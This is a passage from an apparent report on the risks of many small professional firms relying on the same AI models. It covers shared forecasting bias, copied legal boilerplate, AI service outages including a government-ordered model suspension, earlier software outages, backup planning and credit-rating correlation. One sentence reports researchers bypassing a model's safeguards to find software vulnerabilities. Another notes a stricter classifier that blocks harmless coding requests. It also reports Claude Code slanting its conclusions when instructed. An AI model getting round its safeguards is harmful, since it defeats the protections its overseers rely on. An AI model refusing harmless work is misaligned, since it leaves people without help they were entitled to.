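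An application vendor's instructions can also push conclusions in one direction. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its reports supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, although its statistical estimates barely changed. One badly worded instruction from a vendor could therefore affect the conclusions of every firm that uses its product.

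### Whether forecasters absorbed the models' bias

If models share a bias, people who consult them may come to share it too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro, is a rare attempt to test this outside a laboratory. Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes". A model's error on each question was its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

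The correlation between models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Some models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, but removing 154 suspect questions only changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

Part of this correlation comes from the way Spiro measured error. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome would push both errors up or down together. Spiro compares the correlation with a human range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. A fairer comparison would apply the same measure to individual people on the same 568 questions.

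Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved towards the actual outcomes, as forecasters do when news arrives. After allowing for the movement towards outcomes, the community moved only about 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points that separated them, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

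That result is weak evidence that no influence exists. If the true effect were as large as the one observed, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but the study's margin of error implies closer to 1,300. The second forecast also came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have been using it regularly. Spiro's models were released later still, so nobody could have consulted them at the time.

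In a third test, Spiro compared the models' average bias with the community's across five subjects, such as technology and health. The two patterns were similar before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87) and dissimilar afterwards (-0.28), whereas they should have become more alike if AI bias were spreading. With only five subjects, and 60 questions in the later period, the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro attributes the earlier match to the models having learned existing human biases from what people had written. If so, a professional who consults a model may mistake a repeated old misconception for independent support.

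Metaculus forecasters are also a poor guide to how small firms behave. They were much more accurate than the three models and had a public record to protect, so they had more reason to overrule a model's answer than a sole practitioner who asks about an unfamiliar area of law.

### A clause that lawyers copied for decades

Professionals can produce a monoculture without AI. Many government bonds contain a *pari passu* clause, which promises that the debt will rank equally with the government's other debts. When a company goes bankrupt, equal ranking helps decide what each creditor gets. Governments can't go through bankruptcy that way, so the clause's purpose in their bonds was unclear, but lawyers copied it from one bond to the next for decades.

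In 2000, the investment fund Elliott Associates persuaded a Brussels court that a standard clause in Peru's debt contracts stopped the country from paying its other creditors unless it also paid Elliott a proportionate share. Peru settled. For *The 3½ Minute Transaction* (2013), Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott studied more than a thousand government bond contracts and interviewed hundreds of practitioners. They found that lawyers made almost no attempt to clarify the clause in most contracts written after the ruling. They blamed the economics of large law firms, which earn money by completing many deals quickly and gain little by redesigning a standard term.

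The danger became much clearer in 2012, when an American appeal court upheld a similar reading against Argentina. Court orders later stopped Argentina from paying investors who had accepted reduced terms unless it also fully paid those who had refused. Argentina defaulted in 2014. Other governments had already sold bonds with similar clauses, which their lawyers could not simply rewrite.

The wider damage was smaller than many feared. The American courts tied their ruling to Argentina's unusual conduct, and in 2016 a New York judge held that a government does not break the clause merely by paying some creditors and not others. Standardisation also helped fix the problem. In 2014 the International Capital Market Association, an industry body, published a clearer clause, which was adopted in many new bonds.

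Stephen Choi, Gulati and Scott reported in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017) that the copied clauses varied because small changes had crept in over the years, often for no identifiable reason. Lawyers ended up with different wording but shared a failure to ask what the clause was for.

AI could make such a problem better or worse. A model can explain an obscure clause in seconds and warn every drafter about a ruling like the one in Brussels. But if the defective wording is also the most common in its training data, the model may offer it to every firm that asks for a standard clause. Large, well-paid firms took more than a decade to fix this clause, so a small firm is unlikely to do better by rereading a draft that looks normal.

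### When uniformity is an improvement

Variety among professionals is often just inconsistency. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, so a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter was free.

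Doctors' judgments vary in a similar way. In *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source*, six doctors all chose the same treatment in only 15% of 40 fictional cases of shoulder dislocation. When two people entered the same cases into ChatGPT, its answers were consistent 70% of the time. The comparison favors ChatGPT because two answers are more likely to match than six, and consistent advice can still be wrong.

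Kahneman and colleagues split average error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose 1,000 accountants each value a different client's family business. Working separately, they have no bias, but their noise is £50,000. With a shared model, their valuations are £20,000 too high on average, but their noise falls to £10,000. The typical error for a client, the square root of the mean squared error, drops from £50,000 to about £22,400, so each client is better off on average.

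Someone exposed to all 1,000 valuations, such as a tax authority, may still be worse off. The separate errors mostly cancel out, leaving a total typically about £1.6 million from the truth (£50,000 × √1,000). The shared errors add up to about £20 million.

Some studies suggest that AI reduces noise without such a loss of accuracy. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), most groups of doctors chose liver cancer treatments more accurately with a model's help, and they differed less from one another. The model's developers ran that test themselves. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that where GPT-4 improved law students' work, it helped the weakest students most. Clients of small firms can rarely judge a lawyer's skill in advance, so they would benefit if the gap between weaker and stronger lawyers narrowed.

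Standard forms and clinical guidelines save money for similar reasons. An investor who knows the usual bond terms can concentrate on the unusual ones, and a doctor who follows a guideline doesn't have to review the research for every patient. Professionals used both long before AI, so a shared model sometimes only replaces one common source with another.

### Where variety is worth keeping

Variety in professional judgment is useful when nobody yet knows the best answer and people can learn from the results. Suppose a new statute has two plausible readings. If a model suggests the first to 95% of lawyers, courts may take years to hear a good argument for the second. Once a high court has settled the point, further disagreement is mostly noise, and clients benefit when every lawyer gives the same answer.

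Disputes offer some protection because the opposing lawyer is paid to find another reading and can tell the same model to argue for it. Nobody has that job when a solicitor drafts a will or an accountant prepares a routine tax return. Similarly, the *pari passu* clause went largely unchallenged while lawyers were only drafting it, and its weakness emerged when a creditor had a reason to attack it. Shared models are therefore more likely to leave an unexamined assumption in documents that no opponent reads for years.

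Variety also matters when clients differ. One patient may accept a risky operation for a chance of a longer life, while another with the same disease would refuse it. Random differences between doctors don't serve either patient well, because each may happen to see the wrong doctor. They need advice that changes with their own circumstances and values, which a single model could in principle provide. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the ethical considerations in their cases, three models changed their recommendations 23% of the time, compared with less than 9% when only the wording changed. The models therefore responded to more than wording, but they usually kept the same recommendation.

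Unusual patients are at greater risk because a model's most common suggestion usually reflects the typical case. A doctor who knows that a patient has a rare condition can ask the model about it. If the condition is unrecognised, the patient depends on some doctor considering an unlikely explanation, and that becomes less likely if every doctor starts from the same short list.

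## When a shared service stops or changes for every firm at once

Firms that share a model have to cope if it stops answering, or starts answering differently, and this usually happens to all of them on the same day. Four kinds of event can cause it:

| Event | What a firm loses | Usual substitute | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Some or all of a supplier's service | Another supplier, or manual work | Often hours, but sometimes weeks after a cyberattack |
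| Withdrawal ordered by law | One model, or everything from one supplier | Models that the order doesn't cover | Nobody knows at the start |
| Supplier's commercial decision | A model at its old price or on its old terms | An older model or a different product | Usually for good, but often with notice |
| Unannounced update | Nothing visible, though the answers change | The previous version, if it is still on sale | Until somebody notices |

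How long a small firm can wait for the service to return depends on its work. A solicitor drafting a will that the client wants next month can wait a week, but one whose client's claim expires at midnight can't wait an afternoon. A GP with a patient in the room can't wait ten minutes.

AI models are easier to do without than some shared services. A solicitor who loses an AI drafting tool can still write letters without it. But when Scotland's Register of Insolvencies went offline for several days in December 2024, the Law Society of Scotland (2024) warned that property sales requiring an insolvency search could not settle until the register reopened.

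### Outages lasting a few hours

An AI outage may affect only some requests. On 3 March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced errors on and off for about seven and a half hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's status updates. A lawyer could probably have got an answer by retrying or switching models.

Switching was harder on Thursday 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok all had problems at once. In London time, Claude's lasted from about 2.23pm to 5.16pm and Grok's from about 2.30pm to 6.05pm, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. OpenAI traced its problems to a routing error that began at about 3.43pm. Its status entry, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), shows a fix at 5.55pm. For about an hour and a half, a solicitor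 who switched from one of the three to another might still have had problems, although some Claude models recovered sooner, as IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records.

Nobody has shown that the three failures had a common cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI but has not said whether the Memphis outage affected Claude. Some people suggested that users locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. This is plausible but unproven. The big cloud hosts reported no faults. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident.

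CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that separate failures that overlap can be as disruptive as a shared one. During such an outage, the cause makes little difference to a firm whose backup is a rival chatbot. The cause matters more when the firm is choosing a backup, because two competing developers may rent space in the same data centre.

Two earlier failures outside AI were larger. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused the global IT outage mentioned earlier. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took some organisations days. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Virginia at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud host, disrupted websites and apps for about 15 hours. Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority were among those affected. A small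 British firm that had never been an Amazon customer could also have lost access to its software that day if the software's supplier relied on Amazon.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government caused an unusual AI stoppage in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5.21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received an export-control order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States.

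Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed with the decision. It later found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

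American organisations approved by the government regained access first. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

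Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, starting with its own platform and apps, and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. An application vendor that bought Claude through one of those clouds therefore had to wait longer than one that bought it directly. Many subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits.

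The US Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers described this power as a "kill switch". Firms outside the United States have more reason to worry, because the June order targeted only foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, British lawyers could have lost the model while American lawyers kept it.

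### Why law firms were little affected

Two trade journalists predicted in Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withdrawal highlights geopolitical risk* that the withdrawal would have little immediate effect on law firms. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few legal organisations had begun using it for live work. Most legal AI products ran on Claude Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, all of which remained available. Harvey's customers had early access to Fable 5 only if they opted in. The journalists did not count disrupted firms, but their reasons are convincing.

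Losing an established model would have been much more disruptive. If the order had covered the Claude Sonnet model behind a popular drafting product, every firm that used the product would have needed a replacement on Monday morning. A vendor that already ran several developers' models could have redirected the work fairly quickly, but one that relied on Claude alone would have had to adapt its instructions to another model and test the results. Meanwhile, its customers would have had to choose between an untested tool and none. The remaining suppliers would also have received a rush of extra work, perhaps more than they could handle.

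An order against all of Anthropic's models would have been even worse, because it would have removed the easiest substitutes. A firm using two of the Claude-based products named earlier could have had trouble with both.

An eighteen-day suspension would take up most of the 21-day appeal period in the earlier example. Firms also didn't know how long the suspension would last, so on 13 June a firm that needed Fable 5 couldn't tell whether a week spent moving to another product would be wasted.

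### Changed terms and changed answers

A supplier can make a model unusable for some firms by changing how it handles their data. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping users' data from those models for 30 days to support its safety work, although several business customers had agreements under which it kept none. A law firm that had promised its clients that no AI supplier would store their documents could not have used Fable 5 without breaking that promise. It could have stayed on an older model, but only while Anthropic still offered one on the old terms.

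The supplier may depend on another company's commercial decisions. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX reserves the right to take back the computing capacity it leases to Anthropic "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm and called the condition a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

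Developers usually announce price rises and the retirement of old models in advance, so firms have longer to prepare than they do in an outage. With an unannounced update, firms get no warning and the service keeps running. For example, a tool that has always flagged a missing break clause in a lease might stop doing so for every firm that uses it, and none of them would have an obvious reason to check.

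In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the updated June version. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, although GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over that period. The share of GPT-4's computer code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Even a harmless change of format like this can break a product that a vendor built around the old format.

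Fable 5 also changed slightly when it returned from its suspension. Anthropic had added a stricter classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) and acknowledged that it would block more harmless coding requests than before. The service passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The change should rarely affect legal drafting. But if a lawyer uses Claude through another company's product, that company may decide whether the lawyer sees the notice.

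The harm from an outage depends on how long a firm can manage without the service, but a silent update that introduces errors does more harm the longer firms keep using it. If 1,000 firms each ask for ten answers a day, and an update makes one more answer in every 1,000 wrong, the firms together receive ten extra wrong answers a day. That adds up to 200 after 20 working days, and professionals may have passed many of them on to clients.

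### The tax-software outage of 2019

To date, failures of ordinary software have shown more clearly than any AI outage what small firms do when a shared service stops for days. On 6 May 2019, Wolters Kluwer, which sells CCH tax software to American accountants, detected malware on its network and took many of its systems offline.

The malware incident at Wolters Kluwer affected firms differently depending on where their CCH software ran. Accountants who used the hosted version, CCH Axcess, lost every program they licensed on it. Those who ran CCH software on their own computers lost only electronic filing and the ability to buy extra licences for single returns, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Wolters Kluwer CCH Systems Recovering from Malware Incident* (2019). The company's support phone line was also down, and it made no public statement until 10pm. Most of Axcess was working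 again by Wednesday, and electronic filing returned on Thursday afternoon.

Many company, partnership and charity returns were due on 15 May, six days after electronic filing came back. If the outage had started a week later, it would have run past the deadline. Some accountants were already making other plans, and one told fellow users that the firm would re-enter finished returns in another company's software if it had to, the finance magazine CFO reported.

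Wolters Kluwer (2019) told customers that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had given affected filers until 22 May. The IRS (2019) was more guarded, encouraging people to file on time or apply for an extension. It told anyone who did neither to write "Late filed return due to CCH Software Outage" on the return when asking it to waive the penalty. Because many firms shared the outage and the IRS already knew about it, that one phrase was enough to identify the problem, whereas an accountant whose own computer had broken would have had to explain it individually.

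### The conveyancing outage of 2023

CTS, an IT company that serves law firms, suffered a cyberattack in November 2023. The attack disrupted about 80 firms, according to the trade publication Today's Conveyancer, though early reports suggested up to 200. Some firms lost email, phones and the systems that held their case files, and couldn't exchange contracts or complete property sales. The Law Gazette reported that dozens of clients due to move that week had complained of collapsed deals and cancelled removal vans.

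One firm kept some sales going by rebuilding its files from sent and deleted emails, but told Today's Conveyancer that the work took "10 times longer". CTS was still restoring its services on 1 December, nine days after the first reports.

The failure also affected people whose solicitors had never used CTS. House sales often form a chain, in which each family needs the money from its own sale to buy the next house, so one solicitor who can't complete can delay several other sales. Firms were also asked whether the attack had affected them, and feared that mortgage lenders would suspend them from their lists of approved solicitors. The outage could therefore have lost them future work as well as current sales.

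### The medical-payments outage of 2024

In February 2024, a cyberattack hit Change Healthcare, a clearinghouse that passes claims and payments between American medical practices and insurers. Doctors could still see patients, but many stopped getting paid. The American Medical Association published two informal surveys, the first titled *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024). Most responses came from practices with fewer than ten doctors.

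| Share of respondents who reported each problem | 26 March–3 April | 19–24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue from unpaid claims | 80% | 90% |
| Used personal funds to cover expenses | 55% | 62% |
| Could not pay staff wages | 31% | 34% |
| Reduced office hours | 15% | 15% |

The higher April figures don't show that conditions got worse, because about 590 people answered the second survey, compared with more than 1,400 for the first, and they weren't all the same people. Practices in trouble were probably more likely to respond to either survey, so the figures may overstate how common the problems were across the profession. Even so, the April figures show that hundreds of practices were in serious difficulty two months after the attack.

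Changing supplier during the crisis was slow and expensive. In the first survey, 48% of respondents had turned to another clearinghouse, and one put the cost of setting up a backup at about $10,000. In the AMA's follow-up survey, 54% of those who had not switched cited the time it would take, and 32% said their practice software didn't support a switch. One practice that switched had 9,000 claims denied.

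Insurers were less forgiving than the IRS had been. In the follow-up, 27% of respondents said insurers had denied claims for missing a filing deadline. Patients suffered too. One doctor said a patient went two months without a drug because she couldn't afford the cash price, and her disease flared badly.

Losing an AI assistant would do less damage than this to most practices today, because they can still send bills and book appointments without it. The damage would be closer to this if they also handed those tasks to AI agents.

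### How far one failure spreads

In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2023) measured how an outage at one technology provider affected its customers and other firms. The provider, which they don't name, ran core services for some American banks and went offline for several days after a cyberattack. They used confidential payment records to compare banks that relied on the provider with banks that didn't, before and during the attack.

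The effects spread in three rounds. First, the provider's customers couldn't send payments in the usual way through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. On the worst day they sent 33% fewer payments than the comparison banks, and 46% less by value. Second, banks that had never used the provider received less money than they expected. Small banks with little in reserve tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and larger ones from other banks. Third, those banks might have sent fewer payments and passed the shortage on. They largely avoided this because the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening and they used the extra time to catch up.

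Backup plans more than halved the initial damage. The outage disrupted 0.32% of all Fedwire payments on the first day, but it would have disrupted 0.7% if the provider's customers had not switched to slower manual methods. These methods cost little, but staff needed authorisation in advance and had to prove their identity, so the banks started slowly each day. The plans that helped did not include using a second provider.

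In the published version, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) add that large banks performed better, which fits the experience of small medical practices. But banks are an optimistic guide to how small professional firms would cope. Unlike a conveyancer whose client is waiting outside a locked house, the banks had money in reserve and a central bank ready to lend to them and extend its opening hours.

### Whether firms would fail less often alone

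Shared services can still be more reliable than the systems they replace. Kotidis and Schreft note that a large provider can spend more on security than any one of its customers. A four-partner law firm that keeps its files on its own server may have nobody to repair it on a Friday night. The Simplify group of conveyancing firms ran its own systems but still suffered a major outage after a security incident in November 2021, as the Law Gazette reported.

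News coverage makes shared services look worse than they are compared with firms' own servers. Reporters cover an outage that hits 80 law firms at once, but probably not 80 separate server failures over a year, even if those failures harm clients just as much.

For example, 1,000 firms might each lose three working days a year to faults in their own systems, or one day a year to a fault in a service they all share. The shared service saves them 2,000 days of lost work in total. But with separate systems, only about 12 firms are down on a typical working day, and another firm can probably take on an urgent client. With the shared service, all 1,000 are down on the same day, and there may be no other firm to take the client. Each firm would still be better off with the shared service unless being unable to pass work on made that one day more than three times as harmful as a day lost to a fault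 in its own system.

A popular provider is also a more attractive target for attackers, and its customers may do less to protect themselves because they assume it will protect them. These are reasons to prepare for its failure, but not necessarily to leave it. Small firms can't run the most capable AI models on their own machines anyway, because the developers don't allow it.

### What suppliers and small firms can prepare

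Suppliers can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few customers first. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors from one to five per 1,000 answers, and each of 1,000 firms asks for 50 answers a week. If every firm gets the update at once, the product gives about 250 seriously wrong answers in the first week. If only 50 firms get it, the total across all 1,000 firms is about 60, and about 50 of those would have happened anyway. After its 2024 failure, CrowdStrike promised to stage its updates this way. The method works well for crashes, which people notice at once, but less well for errors such as a misread statute, because the trial may end long before anyone finds the mistake.

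Some developers let customers "pin" a model by staying on a version, identified by its date, that the developer undertakes not to change. This gives a vendor time to test the next version before moving its customers to it. But pinning can't keep a model available after a government order or beyond its retirement date, and other parts of the service can still change. Similarly, in 2024 some CrowdStrike customers who had chosen to stay on an older version of its software still received the faulty update, because it was a separate file. A small firm usually can't pin a model itself, but it can ask whether its vendor does.

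The firm can also check for unannounced changes by asking the product the same 20 or 30 old questions each month, using questions whose answers it already knows. That is far too few questions to find rare errors, but the check could reveal a large change in how the product handles the firm's ordinary work.

A second supplier helps most if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. If each of two suppliers is down for ten of a firm's 2,000 working hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about three minutes a year. If one of those ten hours comes from a cause they share, such as a common data centre, the overlap rises to just over an hour a year. The September outages lasted longer than that, so a single afternoon with both suppliers down can equal several years' expected overlap.

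The second supplier also has to be ready before the firm needs it. The medical practices that tried to switch in 2024 lost time sorting out software and contracts, which they might have done earlier. For an AI product, the firm could agree the confidentiality terms, set up logins and use the product for one real task every few months. It should also ask which model the second product uses, because if both products it pays for depend on the same model, they may stop at the same time.

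A firm can also keep an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own computer. The developer cannot then withdraw the model or change it remotely, and it works without an internet connection. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading ones, which is good enough for an emergency. However, they need expensive hardware, and the smaller versions that run on an office computer make more mistakes. A local model also loses access to online legal databases when the connection fails, so it would be safer for summarising a client's documents than for finding case law. Someone in the firm would have to maintain the model, and a sole practitioner might reasonably decide that it isn't worth the time.

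The cheapest backup is staff who can do the work without AI, but they may lose the skill if they rarely use it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides some evidence of this. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so other changes could explain part of the drop. Firms can guard against this loss of skill by having each person do some routine work without AI, especially trainees who have only ever done it with AI.

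Staff who can work without the service still need their files. The conveyancers who spent days searching old emails in 2023 knew how to complete a sale but had lost the papers. A small firm can keep a recent copy of the files for its live matters somewhere its main supplier doesn't control, along with a list of the coming month's deadlines and the phone numbers of the clients they affect.

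## What credit ratings show about shared outside judgment

A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In 2007 and 2008, thousands of investors found that ratings they had all relied on were far too high. The harm came from correlation risk rather than an outage, since the agencies kept operating throughout.

### How investors came to rely on three agencies

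A pension fund that owns bonds from 500 borrowers can't examine every borrower's accounts. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch do this once for all investors, and grade each bond on a scale that starts at AAA for the safest. Bonds rated BBB− or higher count as "investment grade", and lower ones as "speculative grade" or "junk".

Regulators then made this reliance compulsory for many investors. In 1936 they barred American banks from holding bonds below investment grade. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to enforce its rule on how much capital stockbrokers must hold. Its staff approved the three agencies that already dominated the market (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The SEC did not define what made an agency eligible, and it approved only four more in the next 25 years. Investors could still take advice from other agencies, but those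 agencies' ratings did not count under the rule.

At the end of 2023, S&P had 49.96% of all outstanding ratings from SEC-registered agencies, Moody's had 31.73% and Fitch had 12.46%, according to an SEC staff report (2025). Their combined share was 94.15%, down from 98.8% in 2007. Without government bonds, which make up most of the total, their share falls to about 79%. In Britain they had about 92% of the market in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

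These shares can understate how much investors depend on the two largest agencies, because most bonds have several ratings. Richard Sibthorpe, an executive at the smaller agency Morningstar DBRS, counted 5,588 American investment-grade corporate bonds for *Finishing What Congress Started*. S&P had rated 94.3% of them and Moody's 98.6%, so at least 92.9% had ratings from both.

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American regulators to stop relying on ratings, but much of the reliance remained in private contracts. Sibthorpe notes that the investment guidelines of pension funds and insurers routinely name S&P and Moody's, and that a leading family of bond indices recognises only the three large agencies. He has a commercial interest in changing this, but his explanation fits the market shares. In asset-backed securities, where a borrower can easily use a different agency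 for its next deal, DBRS and another smaller agency, KBRA, now account for about a third of outstanding ratings.

### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

The ratings that failed worst were in structured finance, which turns a pool of loans into securities with different levels of risk. Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010). It also rated $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), many of which held mortgage-backed securities. The process worked as follows:

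1. A bank pooled thousands of mortgages.
2. It sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The junior tranche took the first losses, and the senior tranche lost money only once the layers below it had nothing left.
3. Agencies rated each tranche, and gave the senior ones AAA.
4. A CDO manager bought lower-rated tranches from many pools, combined them and sold a new set of tranches, many of which were also rated AAA.

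Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the arithmetic with two bonds. Each bond pays $1 or, with a probability *p* of 10%, nothing. A bank pools them and sells two tranches of $1 each. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If ρ is the correlation between the two defaults, the senior tranche fails with probability:

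*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

This is the same formula that gives the chance of two AI models both being wrong when their error rates are equal. The results depend heavily on ρ:

| Default correlation (ρ) | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

An agency that assumed no correlation when ρ was 0.2 would underestimate the senior tranche's risk by almost two-thirds. The pool as a whole would be no riskier than the agency thought, since the two columns always add up to 20%. But because of the correlation, the senior investor, who had paid for safety, would bear some of the risk that the junior investor expected to bear.

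Pooling the tranches again makes the rating more fragile. Suppose a CDO manager combines two junior tranches from separate pools, each with a 19% chance of failure, and sells a new senior tranche that fails only if both do. If the pools are independent, the new tranche has a 3.6% chance of failing. A correlation of 0.2 between them raises that to 6.7%, and it rises to 19% if the junior tranches always fail together.

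Coval and colleagues also simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, with a 5% chance of default over five years and a correlation of 0.2 within each pool. They combined the middle tranches of all 40 into a second pool, whose own middle tranche qualified for AAA. When they raised the correlation to 0.4, that tranche's rating fell to the B range, well below investment grade, while the senior tranche of a single pool fell only to the A range. Doubling the correlation is a fairly large error, but a smaller one, raising the bonds' default rate from 5% to 7.5%, also took the repackaged tranche from AAA to the BBB range.

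Agencies had few past defaults to base these estimates on, because lending to "subprime" borrowers, those with weak credit records, had grown only recently. The pools also contained many mortgages from the same areas and years. When house prices fell, more borrowers defaulted than expected, many at the same time, and lenders recovered less from each. The correlation estimate was therefore one of several mistakes that all made the securities look safer than they were.

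The mistakes affected thousands of securities at once because the agencies rated them in much the same way. S&P, Moody's and Fitch all offered CDO rating tools based on versions of one mathematical method, the copula. It gives each borrower a random score, treats those with the lowest scores as defaulting, and uses an assumed correlation to make the scores rise and fall together. If an agency used such a tool to rate 1,000 deals like the two-bond example, with the correlation ρ set at 0, it would expect ten senior tranches to fail. If ρ were actually 0.2, it should expect 28, and all 1,000 ratings would be too generous.

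In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans, including 14% of those that started at AAA. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings about more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 final report found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

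Some of these securities would have failed together even if the ratings had been right. A large pool averages out individual bad luck, such as one borrower's illness, so a senior tranche loses money mainly when the whole economy does badly. But AAA was supposed to mean that a security could withstand almost anything, so a recession alone can hardly explain why 83% of these securities lost that rating.

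### Shared error and the conflict of interest

Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription. Since 1970 the agencies have charged the issuer, the company or bank selling the debt, which prefers a high rating. By 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance. The agencies may have been wrong because their models were wrong, because generous ratings brought in business, or both. The remedy depends on the cause, because a greater variety of models would do little about an incentive to please issuers.

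*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared 916 CDOs with the results of one leading agency's own model. The agency often approved a larger AAA tranche than its model supported. In an earlier version of the paper, the difference averaged 12.1%, so the agency would typically approve $100 million where the model supported about $89 million. The deals that did worst on the model received the largest increases, and deals with larger increases later suffered more severe downgrades.

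The model's direct results were more accurate than the ratings the agency published. This is good evidence that something other than the shared model made the ratings worse, and commercial pressure is the obvious candidate. The model could still have been badly wrong, even if it was more accurate than the published ratings. Model error and commercial pressure are also hard to separate completely, because an agency that wants to please issuers can choose lenient assumptions when it builds the model.

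*Rating Shopping or Catering?* compared S&P with Moody's. The agencies often made different assumptions about default correlation, and even about the quality of the underlying loans. Yet the AAA tranches they approved were typically identical in size, and each agency went further beyond what its own model supported when the other's assumptions were more lenient. Investors paid extra for securities rated AAA by both agencies, but those securities defaulted more often than ones rated AAA by only one.

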